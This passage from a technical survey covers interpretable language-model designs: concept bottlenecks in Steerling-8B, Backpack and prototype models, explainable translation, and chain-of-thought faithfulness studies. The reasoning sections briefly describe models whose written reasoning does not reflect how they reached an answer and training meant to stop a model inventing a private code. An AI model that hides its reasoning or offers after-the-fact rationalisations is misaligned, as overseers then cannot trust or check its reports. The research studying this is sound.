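The first is the error in predicting the masked tokens. The second compares the named activations with the labels. Each label covers a whole passage, so before comparing, the program computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once, which is $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$ for activations $k_t$. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens give a probability of 78%.

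The third error trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of $h$ that the correct named concepts would not account for, which shrinks the remainder. The fourth penalizes correlations between the named and unnamed parts, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones. The program also sets some of the remainder to zero at random, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, to make it less reliable.

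Information can also leak into a named concept. The activation for "sports" might be slightly higher when the athlete is a woman, for instance, and later computation could use this difference even though the concept's name doesn't mention gender. The token error encourages such leaks because extra information helps prediction. To counter this, Madsen and colleagues always replaced the model's activations with the correct labels at first, then did so half the time, and phased the labels out in a final stage. In a small-scale test, phasing them out too early hardly affected accuracy, but a language model rated how well the concept vectors matched their names at only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the labels stayed in use half the time.

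### What passes around the names

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction comes from the concepts by adding up the absolute contribution of each channel to a token's score and computing the concept channels' share of the total. In the "espresso" example, this is 2.7 out of 3.4, or 79%. Steerling-8B averaged 87.6%, rising to 89.3% after instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions. The remainder is small, but it can still decide between two tokens with similar scores.

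The 87.6% combines named and unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts must be smaller. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unnamed concepts that respond to British spelling, to "you" in six languages, and to broken Unicode characters. The researchers identified these after training by looking at the tokens each vector favours, but a concept bottleneck was supposed to avoid that kind of interpretation. On a measure of coherence computed from the vectors, unnamed concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30, and named ones 0.35 to 0.45.

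To address worries about the remainder, Guide Labs tested the trained model without it. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that those benchmark scores don't depend much on hidden information in the remainder. The experiment doesn't show what information the unnamed concepts carry, and its result may not hold for writing long texts.

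The remainder seems to matter for learning. When Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without one, its prediction error was higher throughout. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had only the named and unnamed channels. Every prediction in that design passed through concepts, though most of them had no names.

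Named concepts are also limited in what they can explain, because each has a fixed vector and so always favours the same tokens. An arithmetic concept can raise the scores of numbers in general, but if it favours "42" over "43" in one sum, it does so in every sum. The information about which number is correct has to come from the exact mix of activations, the unnamed concepts or the remainder.

The 32 layers below the concept layer are an ordinary transformer with latent representations. A person can see that "coffee" raised the score of "espresso", but not how those layers arrived at a high activation for "coffee". The model can estimate which words of the prompt affected the output by comparing each word with a mask, which is fair because the model saw masks throughout training. This identifies influential words, but not the steps between them and the answer. Madsen and colleagues say they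 don't claim the whole model is understandable, and Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a post about the paper, calls it "not a fully transparent model".

### Do people recognize the concepts?

A language model named the concepts, and it could have given fluent names to meaningless clusters. To check, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that are unusually common in passages with a given label. They ranked each word $w$ for concept $c$ by

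$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)},$$

so a word with a lift of 20 is 20 times as common in those passages as in the text overall.

In the first part of the study, nine people saw only these lists, for 100 concepts. They named each list and rated whether it formed a recognizable concept. They found it recognizable in 55% of the responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

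| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from the same subject area | 2.08 |

The machine-written names were therefore at least as good as the participants' own. However, the study tested only the labels on the training text, so a concept could have a sensible label while its vector in Steerling-8B represents something else. A language model evaluated the vectors separately by rating how well the tokens each one favours most matched the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with significant off-topic tokens and 4 means a good match with minor noise.

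### Steering the model

If a vector represents the concept it is named for, adding it during generation should produce text about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's vector to the transformer's internal vectors at several layers. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either is low.

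| Version and method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After training on steering, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the pretrained model, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors, which is a poor result for a model whose explanations depend on those vectors.

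The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering by adding concept vectors during training and rewarding it for activating the right concept and producing words typical of it. This improved steering without lowering benchmark scores. But it makes successful steering weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model may have learned to react to an added vector without using the concept in the same way when it isn't being steered. A forum post about the model's release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training on the concept labels could similarly make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions.

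The simplest way to suppress a concept is to subtract its contribution from every token's score, but this has side effects. For "academic and commercial publishing", it lowered the scores of words about publishing and also raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because the concept's vector had been lowering their scores. A reader couldn't predict this effect from the concept's name. Madsen and colleagues now subtract only the positive contributions.

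Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding and suppressing the concepts behind harmful answers, such as instructions for making explosives. Adebayo's essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated 2026) reports that this reduced the share of harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved.

### The cost in accuracy

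Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models, next-token and diffusion models with and without concepts, to measure the performance penalty of the concept layer. They concluded that the penalty is small and stays constant with scale. Ismail and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with three sizes of each family, whose average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without concepts.

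The runs that compare models with and without concepts cover less than two orders of magnitude of compute, although the paper describes these experiments as covering three. The largest run used about 1/250 as much compute as Steerling-8B. Within this range, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the prediction error by about 13% for plain next-token models and 15% for those with concepts. For diffusion models, the reductions were 11% without concepts and 15% with them.

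The gap between models with and without concepts shrank as the models grew, probably because the list of concepts stays the same length. The concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. The gap therefore looks unlikely to widen at larger sizes, but nobody has trained an 8-billion-parameter version without concepts for a direct comparison. Steerling-8B's error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the researchers had predicted from the small models.

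The measures of interpretability also improved with compute. Larger models identified the labelled concepts more accurately, relied less on the remainder, and had concept vectors that matched their names better. However, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which should be low, nearly doubled during instruction tuning.

The other evidence on any loss in performance is a comparison with openly available models of similar size. It uses average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and on six afterwards, some of them different.

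| Model | Training compute | Average before tuning | Average after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 times | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 times | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 times | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 times | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 times | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 times | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other models' average of 57.8, a good result for a model trained on so much less compute. After tuning, it scores 26% below their average of 45.4. The most similar model, LLaDA, is also a diffusion model. It used only about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B and scored 10 points higher before tuning and 21 points higher after.

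These gaps can't be attributed to the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Madsen and colleagues report that they masked too much of the text late in pretraining, which lowered scores on tests of knowledge, and included too little mathematics and code. Neither mistake involved concepts, and a final training stage partly repaired both.

### Word senses instead of concepts

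Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, split a token's score in a similar way but don't need labelled data. Each word in the vocabulary has several learned "sense vectors", which are the same in every context. A transformer reads the text so far and gives each sense of each word a weight of zero or more. If $\alpha_{js}$ is the weight of sense $s$ of the word at position $j$, and $c_s(x_j)$ is that sense's vector, the score for a token $y$ is

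$$\ell_y = \sum_{j}\sum_{s} \alpha_{js}\; c_s(x_j)\cdot W_y.$$

The sense vectors account for the entire score. They are not named in advance, but a person can see which words' scores each one raises, and a word's sense vectors tend to represent different aspects of it. Hewitt and colleagues traced some of the model's gender bias to a particular sense vector and reduced the bias by suppressing that vector. The transformer that sets the weights remains opaque, like the lower layers of Steerling-8B.

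At the scale tested, a Backpack model needed only about 37% more parameters than a standard transformer to reach the same prediction error (170 million versus 124 million).

### Prototypes instead of attention

Steerling-8B and Backpack models make the last step of a prediction readable. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) instead change the layers, replacing attention with 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has a prototype, a learned vector that controls what enters and leaves the channel.

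At each position, the model compares the current vector with all 32 prototypes and divides its information among the channels according to similarity. Each channel keeps a running average of what it has received. A later position then reads more from the channels whose prototypes resemble its own vector. If $w_{jk}$ is the share that position $j$ writes to channel $k$, and $V(x_j)$ is the information it writes, the content of the channel at position $i$ is

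$$m_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}\, V(x_j)}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}}.$$

The learned number $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the channel forgets. At 0.5, information from ten positions back keeps 0.1% of its weight, while at 0.95 it keeps 60%. A person can therefore tell from $\beta_k$ whether a channel tracks recent words or longer stretches of text.

Averaging unrelated information together blurs it, so training favours channels that specialize. Yordanov and colleagues found that prototypes came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman". The researchers could also edit the model's behaviour through individual prototypes with little effect on its other predictions. But people assign these names after training, and only the routing is easy to inspect, because the channels still carry latent representations and each layer also has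 an ordinary MLP.

Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error, so lower is better. The largest Prototype Transformer reached 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a LLaMA-type transformer of the same width and depth. Mamba and DeltaNet, two other designs that avoid standard attention, reached 26.5 and 31.5. However, a language model used to compare generated texts ranked the Prototype Transformer's above the standard transformer's.

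The channels save computation because the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, but they limit how much the model can retain. Doubling the context of a smaller version from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised its perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the transformer's fell from 62.7 to 61.9. Making the vectors twice as wide lowered the smaller version's perplexity to about 70 at both lengths. An average over many words is probably a poor substitute for attention in translation, where the model often needs one particular word from the input.

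### Prototypes anchored in training examples

The training examples that influenced a prediction can also explain it. Steerling-8B can retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues say that this resemblance doesn't show that the passages influenced the output. The passages come from a separate search index, and the model doesn't use them to compute its answer.

Ley and colleagues introduced PRISM in 2026. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, each prediction is a mixture of a few learned prototypes with weights of zero or more, and each prototype corresponds to a group of similar training examples. A person can explain an output by looking up the prototypes that produced it and reading their examples. This is about 500 times faster than using influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a training example counted for more or less. Madsen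 and colleagues say PRISM is much smaller than Steerling-8B, but they don't report how much its prototypes reduce accuracy.

Training examples are more concrete than a concept's name and need no labelling. But the reader has to decide what the examples have in common, and two people may see different patterns in the same group.

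## Translation written as a list of read, write and jump operations

When a translation contains a wrong word, it helps to know which source word it came from. Statistical translation systems, which neural models replaced, recorded this in a word alignment, a set of links between translated words and their source words. Neural models have only attention weights, which often differ from proper word links. In *An Operation Sequence Model for Explainable Neural Machine Translation*, Stahlberg, Saunders and Byrne (2018) trained a standard transformer to produce the links together with the translation. Its output is a list of instructions for assembling the translated sentence, instead of the sentence itself.

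### Five operations

A simple program carries out the instructions. It keeps a read head on one word of the source sentence and a write head at one marker in the unfinished translation, which starts as a single marker, X₁. The operations are:

- **POP_SRC** moves the read head one word to the right.
- **INSERT** writes a given word just to the left of the current marker.
- **SET_MARKER** puts a new marker just to the left of the current one, which keeps a place open for words that belong earlier in the sentence.
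- **JMP_BWD** moves the write head to the next marker on the left.
- **JMP_FWD** moves it to the next marker on the right.

The read head never moves back, so all reordering happens in the translation. Stahlberg and colleagues translate a Japanese sentence as "stable operation of 2000 hr was confirmed". In Japanese, "2000 hr" comes first. The table groups the operations by the source word under the read head, and bold type shows the position of the write head:

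| Source word | Operations | Translation so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | SET_MARKER, "2000", POP_SRC | X₂ 2000 **X₁** |
| hr | "hr", POP_SRC | X₂ 2000 hr **X₁** |
| の (of) | JMP_BWD, SET_MARKER, "of", POP_SRC | X₃ of **X₂** 2000 hr X₁ |
| 安定 (stable) | JMP_BWD, "stable", POP_SRC | stable **X₃** of X₂ 2000 hr X₁ |
| 動作 (operation) | "operation", POP_SRC | stable operation **X₃** of X₂ 2000 hr X₁ |
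| を (marks the object) | JMP_FWD, JMP_FWD, "was", POP_SRC | stable operation X₃ of X₂ 2000 hr was **X₁** |
| 確認 (confirmation) | POP_SRC | no change |
| し (do) | "confirmed", POP_SRC | stable operation X₃ of X₂ 2000 hr was confirmed **X₁** |
| た (past tense) | – | no change |

Removing the markers gives the finished sentence. Each English word links to the source word that was under the read head when the program wrote it, so the rows of the table also show the word alignment.

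The first five links are right, but the last two are odd. "Confirmed" links to the verb "do" instead of "confirmation", and "was" links to a particle that marks the object. The translation is still correct. The format also forces some doubtful links, because the read head is always on some word, even when the English word has no Japanese counterpart. Each target word can link to only one source word, although several target words can share the same one. In the German sentence from the first section, "begin" could link to "fangen" or "an", but not both.

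### Converting the training data

Ordinary training data contain sentence pairs without links between words. Stahlberg and colleagues ran Giza++, a statistical alignment program, on the pairs and deleted any links that broke the one-source-word rule. A conversion program then goes through each source sentence from left to right. For every target word linked to the current source word, it finds the gap in the translation where that word belongs and adds the jumps needed to reach it. If other words still have to go before that word in the same gap, the program adds SET_MARKER first. It then adds the word. After the last word linked to that source word, it adds POP_SRC.

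Transformers usually work with pieces of words. Aligning whole words and then applying those alignments to the words' pieces gave slightly better translations than aligning the pieces directly (37.1 versus 36.7 BLEU for Spanish-English).

The transformer learns these lists as if they were sentences, so its output can break the rules. Without constraints, 92.49% of its lists for Japanese were valid. Most of the others stopped before the read head had covered the whole source sentence. During translation, the search therefore allows only jumps to markers that exist and requires exactly one POP_SRC per source token.

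### Accuracy, alignment quality and length

The training sets had between 513,000 and 1 million sentence pairs, far more than in Kim's translation experiment.

| BLEU | Plain transformer | Operation lists |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-English | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| Portuguese-English | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| Japanese-English | 28.1 | 28.8 |

The gains are too small to show that operation lists improve translation. On the Japanese development set, the plain transformer scored 0.2 higher. But using the lists caused little or no loss of accuracy on realistic data, whereas Kim's grammar translated clearly worse than a transformer.

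Researchers measure the quality of links by alignment error rate. If $A$ is the set of links a model produces and $R$ is the reference set, then in the simplest case the rate is

$$1 - \frac{2\,|A \cap R|}{|A| + |R|}.$$

If both sets have seven links and share five, the error rate is about 29%. The operation model's rate was 21.5%. For a recurrent network, taking the highest attention weight as the link gave 63.7%, or 54.7% when training also pushed the attention weights towards existing alignments.

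However, Giza++ produced both the reference links and the training links. The 21.5% therefore measures how well the model imitates Giza++, and a strange link counts as correct if Giza++ makes the same one.

The main drawback is longer output. A translation that keeps the source order needs one operation per source token and one per target token, and reordering adds markers and jumps. The Japanese example takes 21 operations for seven English words. In another example, translating a Portuguese sentence as "appropriate methodologies should be used to analyze these data." took 28 operations, nine of them for reordering, to produce ten tokens (counting the full stop). Stahlberg and colleagues also trained the operation model for 350,000 steps instead of 250,000 and kept eight partial translations during the search instead of four. Translating this way probably takes several times as much computation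 as using a plain transformer.

### What the links explain

The links can help locate an error. One Portuguese sentence used "exterior" for an animal's body shape, and the model wrote "abroad". The link from "abroad" to "exterior" shows that the model chose the wrong sense of that word. The reasons for that choice, and for every jump and marker, are in the transformer's latent representations.

The trace also shows when the read head passes a source word without writing anything, though this doesn't always mean that the translation has left something out. It could have drawn attention to the missing "dark" in the German example, but the read head also writes nothing when it passes the Japanese word for "confirmation", and nothing is missing from that translation.

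It is less clear whether the links are faithful. The list of operations completely determines the translation, but POP_SRC has no effect on the assembled text. Deleting every POP_SRC from the Japanese example leaves the English sentence unchanged. The links depend on where the POP_SRC operations are, so moving them in a finished list can change the links without changing the translation.

The read head doesn't restrict the network either, since the transformer can attend to the whole source sentence at every step. Stahlberg and colleagues note that they did not build the alignments into its architecture, but they found attention heads that follow the read head. One moves to the next source token at each POP_SRC, and another attends to the three tokens to the right of the read head. This suggests that the network tracks the read head but also uses words other than the linked one. A better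 test, which Stahlberg and colleagues did not try, would be to force the read head onto a different word during translation and see whether the model translates that word instead.

### Alignment as a hidden variable

Another approach makes the link part of how the model calculates probabilities. Ordinary attention averages the source vectors and makes one prediction from the average. Bahar, Makarov and Ney (2020), in *Investigation of Transformer-based Latent Attention Models for Neural Machine Translation*, instead had a transformer make a separate prediction for each source position $j$ and then average the predictions:

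$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_j p(j \mid x, y_{<t})\; p(y_t \mid j, x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the target words so far. Suppose "dunkel" has a weight of 0.7 and "Straßen" 0.3, and "dark" has a probability of 0.9 given "dunkel" and 0.1 given "Straßen". The total probability of "dark" is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, and "dunkel" accounts for 95% of it.

The model learns the weights without Giza++. It keeps only the six positions with the highest weights, because each one requires a full set of probabilities over the vocabulary. Even so, the model was about 2.7 times slower than a plain transformer.

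On eight test sets for translating German and Chinese to and from English, BLEU rose by between 0 and 0.9. Bahar and colleagues also measured alignment error against hand-made links. When alignments were taken from the last layer's attention, the error rate fell from 71.4% for the plain transformer to 57.8% for the new model. When attention was averaged over all layers, the rates were 57.1% and 54.8%, so much of the improvement came from moving the alignment information to the last layer. An older recurrent network still did better, at 51.5%.

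These links are also less informative than they look in the formula, because the vector at the position of "dunkel" already contains information from the rest of the sentence, and every prediction also uses the decoder's vector, which depends on the whole source.

Other researchers have obtained better links by training models directly to produce them. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a 2019 transformer that learned both to translate and to align. Its alignments were about as good as Giza++'s, with no loss in translation accuracy, but they were better than Giza++'s only when the model trained on existing alignments. *Neural Machine Translation with Explicit Phrase Alignment* (2019) links phrases instead of words and reports a slight improvement over a standard transformer.

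### Removing the encoder

If source vectors are hard to interpret because the encoder mixes in context, one solution is to remove the encoder. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, trained transformers whose decoders attend directly to the embedding of each source word, combined with its position. A high attention weight on "dunkel" then means that the decoder is taking information from that word alone. They expected this to make attention behave more like a word alignment.

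| Translation into English from | BLEU with encoder | BLEU without | Alignment error with encoder (%) | Alignment error without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 18.9 | 15.9 | – | – |
| German | 32.6 | 29.5 | 43 | 41 |
| Chinese | 20.9 | 18.5 | 43 | 46 |

Translation got worse for all three languages, while the links got slightly better for German and worse for Chinese. The smaller number of parameters doesn't explain the loss, since a smaller full transformer still scored 18.2 on Finnish. Adding back one encoder layer recovered 1.7 of the 3.0 points lost.

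Tang and colleagues found that the decoder without an encoder spread its attention over more source words, apparently because it had to gather the context that the encoder would have supplied. This wider attention makes it harder to link each target word to a single source word. Kim's grammar showed a similar conflict when it used contextual vectors.

### Word links in current language models

Most recent work on alignment looks for links in existing models. *TransAlign* (2025), for example, uses the encoder of a translation model to align a sentence with a finished translation. In *Token Alignment Heads* (2026), Liu, Han and colleagues found a small set of attention heads in language models that map source tokens to target tokens. The heads are largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation performance, while removing other heads at random had little effect.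 This is better evidence than an attention map alone because it shows that translation depends on those heads.

Explicit read and write operations are still used in simultaneous translation, where a system has to start translating before the speaker has finished. In *LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split sentence pairs into matching chunks. They then fine-tuned a model on alternating source and target chunks, with special markers for the end of reading and the end of writing. In one example, the model reads "Avalanche at Washington state ski resort", translates it into Chinese, and then reads the rest of the headline.

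Here the model receives words only when it reads them, so a chunk's translation can't depend on anything later in the sentence, whereas Stahlberg's model can always look ahead. But the links connect chunks instead of words, and the chunks have to stay in their original order. A trace in *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) also gives a written reason for each action, such as an incomplete noun phrase.

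*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses links between translated and source words to control when a system speaks. Google's Gemma 4 drafts the next few words of a translation from the transcript so far. A program then checks eight attention heads, selected in advance for each language pair, to find the source word each drafted word draws on most. It accepts the draft up to the first word whose link points too far ahead of what the speaker has finished saying.

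With a delay of about two seconds, the system scored 28.8 BLEU for English-German, compared with 22.4 for the competition organizers' baseline. For English-Chinese it scored 36.0, below the baseline's 40.9. The links affect the output directly, since a different link can hold a word back, but they describe only a small part of the model's attention. In a diagnostic test, about 81% of the attention in these heads went to parts of the prompt outside the source text, such as the instructions and the translation so far.

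Language models may also translate through something more abstract than word links. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates the heads that determine the target language from those that carry the meaning. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue that a model turns the source sentence into features shared by many languages, then produces the target sentence from them. If so, translation quality should depend mainly on how well the model handles each language separately. They gave each language one score as a source and another as a target. The sum of a pair's two scores accounted for 93% of the variation in BLEU between language pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Aya-23-8B. Fine-tuning on text in a single language also gave a large part of the improvement from fine-tuning on translated texts.

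The BLEU pattern is only indirect evidence. Shared features are also compatible with alignment heads, which could select the source word whose features the model uses next. A link would then show where the model got its information, but the information would still be in latent representations.

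## Written reasoning as the only route from question to answer

Language models can also write out intermediate results in a chain of thought, which is text in ordinary words that they produce before they answer. For example, a model might be asked how much more a 120-pound frog weighs than a frog a tenth of its weight. It might write that 120 / 10 = 12 and 120 − 12 = 108, and then answer 108. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so if the model uses the text to get its answer, the text is a step that readers can inspect.

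The written reasoning only partly accounts for the answer, because the model has another route to it. While the model writes "108", its attention layers can draw on the question and on the vectors at every earlier position, much as Stahlberg's translation model could use more than the word under its read head. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which altering the chain of thought left the answer unchanged, or a misleading cue in the prompt swayed the answer but never appeared in the written reasoning.

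### Why long reasoning needs text

Within a transformer, information only moves up through the layers, and it can return to the first layer only as a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of basic operations between one readable state and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, with 512 pairs summed in the first, 256 in the second, and so on.

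For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, the depth, meaning the longest chain of operations the model can complete without writing anything down, grows in proportion to $L(\log T + \log D)$. Its upper limit is 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. To solve a problem that needs a longer chain, the model must write something down. But many problems need a shorter one, and the argument does not guarantee that the model relied on the steps it wrote.

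### Hiding the question

Viteri and colleagues made written reasoning the only route from question to answer by splitting the task in two. The model first reads the question and writes reasoning up to a fixed length. The same model then predicts the answer from that reasoning alone. It processes the text from scratch, so no vectors computed from the question carry over. The researchers call the method Markovian, the mathematical term for a process whose next state depends only on the current one.

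If $a$ is the correct answer, $c$ is the reasoning, and $c'$ is what the original model writes for the same question, the reward is

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \ln \pi'(a \mid c').$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the answer's probability under the model being trained, and $\pi'$ gives it under a frozen copy of the original model. Neither probability is conditioned on the question. If the correct answer has a probability of 60% after the new reasoning and 10% after the old, the reward is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8.

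Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the model learns what to write by trial and error, as Kim's parser did. It writes several chains of thought for each question. Training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Ordinary gradients also improve the second step, predicting the answer from the text. A third term penalizes the model for writing differently from the original model, which discourages it from inventing a code that only it can read.

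The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version the same way but let it see the question while answering.

| Task (accuracy, %) | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP (simpler maths problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
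| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

The scores in the first column make the gains look larger than they are. The MMLU score there is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the original model often wasted its limited tokens. On one addition problem, it filled its 150 tokens with general advice about adding numbers and never started the addition.

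The last two columns better show how much hiding the question lowers scores. The average drop is 3.6 points, and the difference is within the margin of error on three of the five tasks. On GSM8K, a variant of the training method that also hid the question reached 62.2%, so most of the gap on that task may come from the training method. On MMLU, however, even the best result without the question was 62.8%, about 6 points lower than with it.

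The method works better for some models than others. Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the addition task.

### Testing whether the text matters

To test how much the answers depended on the written reasoning, Viteri and colleagues damaged it by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off one end. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of damage, accuracy fell 8.9 points more when the question was hidden than when it was visible. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on GSM8K. There was no extra loss on addition, because both versions depended heavily on the written reasoning. Each lost about half its correct answers when 20% of the characters were randomly replaced.

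A larger drop in accuracy is expected, since a model that can still see the question can recover from damaged reasoning. The tests confirm that Markovian training stopped the model from bypassing the written reasoning, but they measure only how often the answer stays correct. A direct test of faithfulness would change one written step, say from 12 to 15, and check whether the answer changed to match.

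The second kind of test was to give the text to other models. As Llama's reasoning on GSM8K became more useful to Llama for predicting the answer, it also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 that could hardly decode a hidden message, so this is good evidence that the reasoning is in ordinary language.

The written reasoning may be enough to produce the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model found it. For one addition problem, the trained model wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and continued correctly to "The answer is 761". Any reader, human or machine, can copy the last number without following the steps. The model also sees the question while it writes, so it could work out an answer in its latent representations first and then add a plausible derivation. Viteri and colleagues say their method makes the text sufficient for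 the answer, but they don't claim the text is fully faithful.

They think such after-the-fact reasoning is unlikely, because the model can't solve a hard problem just by reading it. This is convincing for a sum of 15 numbers, which the original model almost never got right, but less so for the frog problem, which takes two short steps.

Viteri and colleagues also tried the method on Wikipedia articles, where the model had to condense 200 tokens into 50 and then predict the next 100 from the short version. It learned to write a summary. A similar bottleneck would probably work badly for translation, because a translator can't drop details, and an intermediate text that kept them all would be little more than a copy of the source or a draft of the translation.

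### Passing vectors instead of words

Latent reasoning models remove the written reasoning. At each reasoning step, the model uses the last layer's vector directly as the next input, instead of choosing a token and looking up its embedding. After a fixed number of these steps, it writes the answer in ordinary text.

The main argument for latent representations is efficiency. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that written reasoning can be very long, which makes it slow and compute-intensive, and that text carries little information per step. One choice from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens conveys at most 16 bits, while the vector it replaces has 768 numbers. In theory, a vector could also hold several lines of reasoning at once.

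Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two designs, both of which learn from written reasoning. Coconut starts as a model that writes its steps, and training replaces them with vectors one at a time. CODI learns to reason in text and in vectors together, and training pulls its internal state just before the answer towards the same values in both modes. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, where the logic task is to work out from a list of "every X is a Y" statements which category something belongs to:

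| Method | Maths correct (%) | Tokens or vectors | Logic correct (%) | Tokens or vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 30.1 | 4.2 | 87.8 | 8.6 |
| Written reasoning | 59.4 | 29.7 | 95.2 | 42.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 10.2 | 97.6 | 14.7 |
| CODI | 56.0 | 13.2 | 99.0 | 17.7 |

CODI scores nearly as well as written reasoning in maths with fewer than half as many steps, and both latent models do better than written reasoning in logic. But their reasoning vectors don't seem to explain the logic scores. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short on two logic tasks, the models nearly always gave the same answers, even with no reasoning vectors. Models that wrote their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers settled.

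Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained individual models to answer directly, after written reasoning, and after latent reasoning, using the same data for all three modes. On the logic tasks, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 points of answering directly, so its advantage in the table probably comes from training on worked solutions. In maths, written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

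### Reading the vectors

The separately trained latent models did need some of their vectors for maths, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode them. They compared each vector with the output weights for every token in the vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens. One problem asked for the total time spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. These tokens were among the closest:

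| Vector | Decoded tokens | Matching step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | Numbers for the crosswords |
| 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 4 | 5, 8 | Numbers for the sudokus |
| 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| 7 | 70 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

A search program looked for complete solutions of this kind by working backwards from the answer. For problems the models got right, it found a correct solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. It found solutions taken from unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five chances each, so the lists aren't long enough to contain almost any solution by chance.

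These figures come from a search that could take starting numbers from the question. When every number had to come from the vectors, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. Those models mostly store intermediate results, and the reader has to infer which numbers went into them.

These results show that latent representations are not necessarily unreadable. A vector has no stated meaning, but it can encode something as plain as the number 40, and a simple method can sometimes recover it. The evidence is strongest for models like these, which learned to compress written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the method may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, without written steps to imitate.

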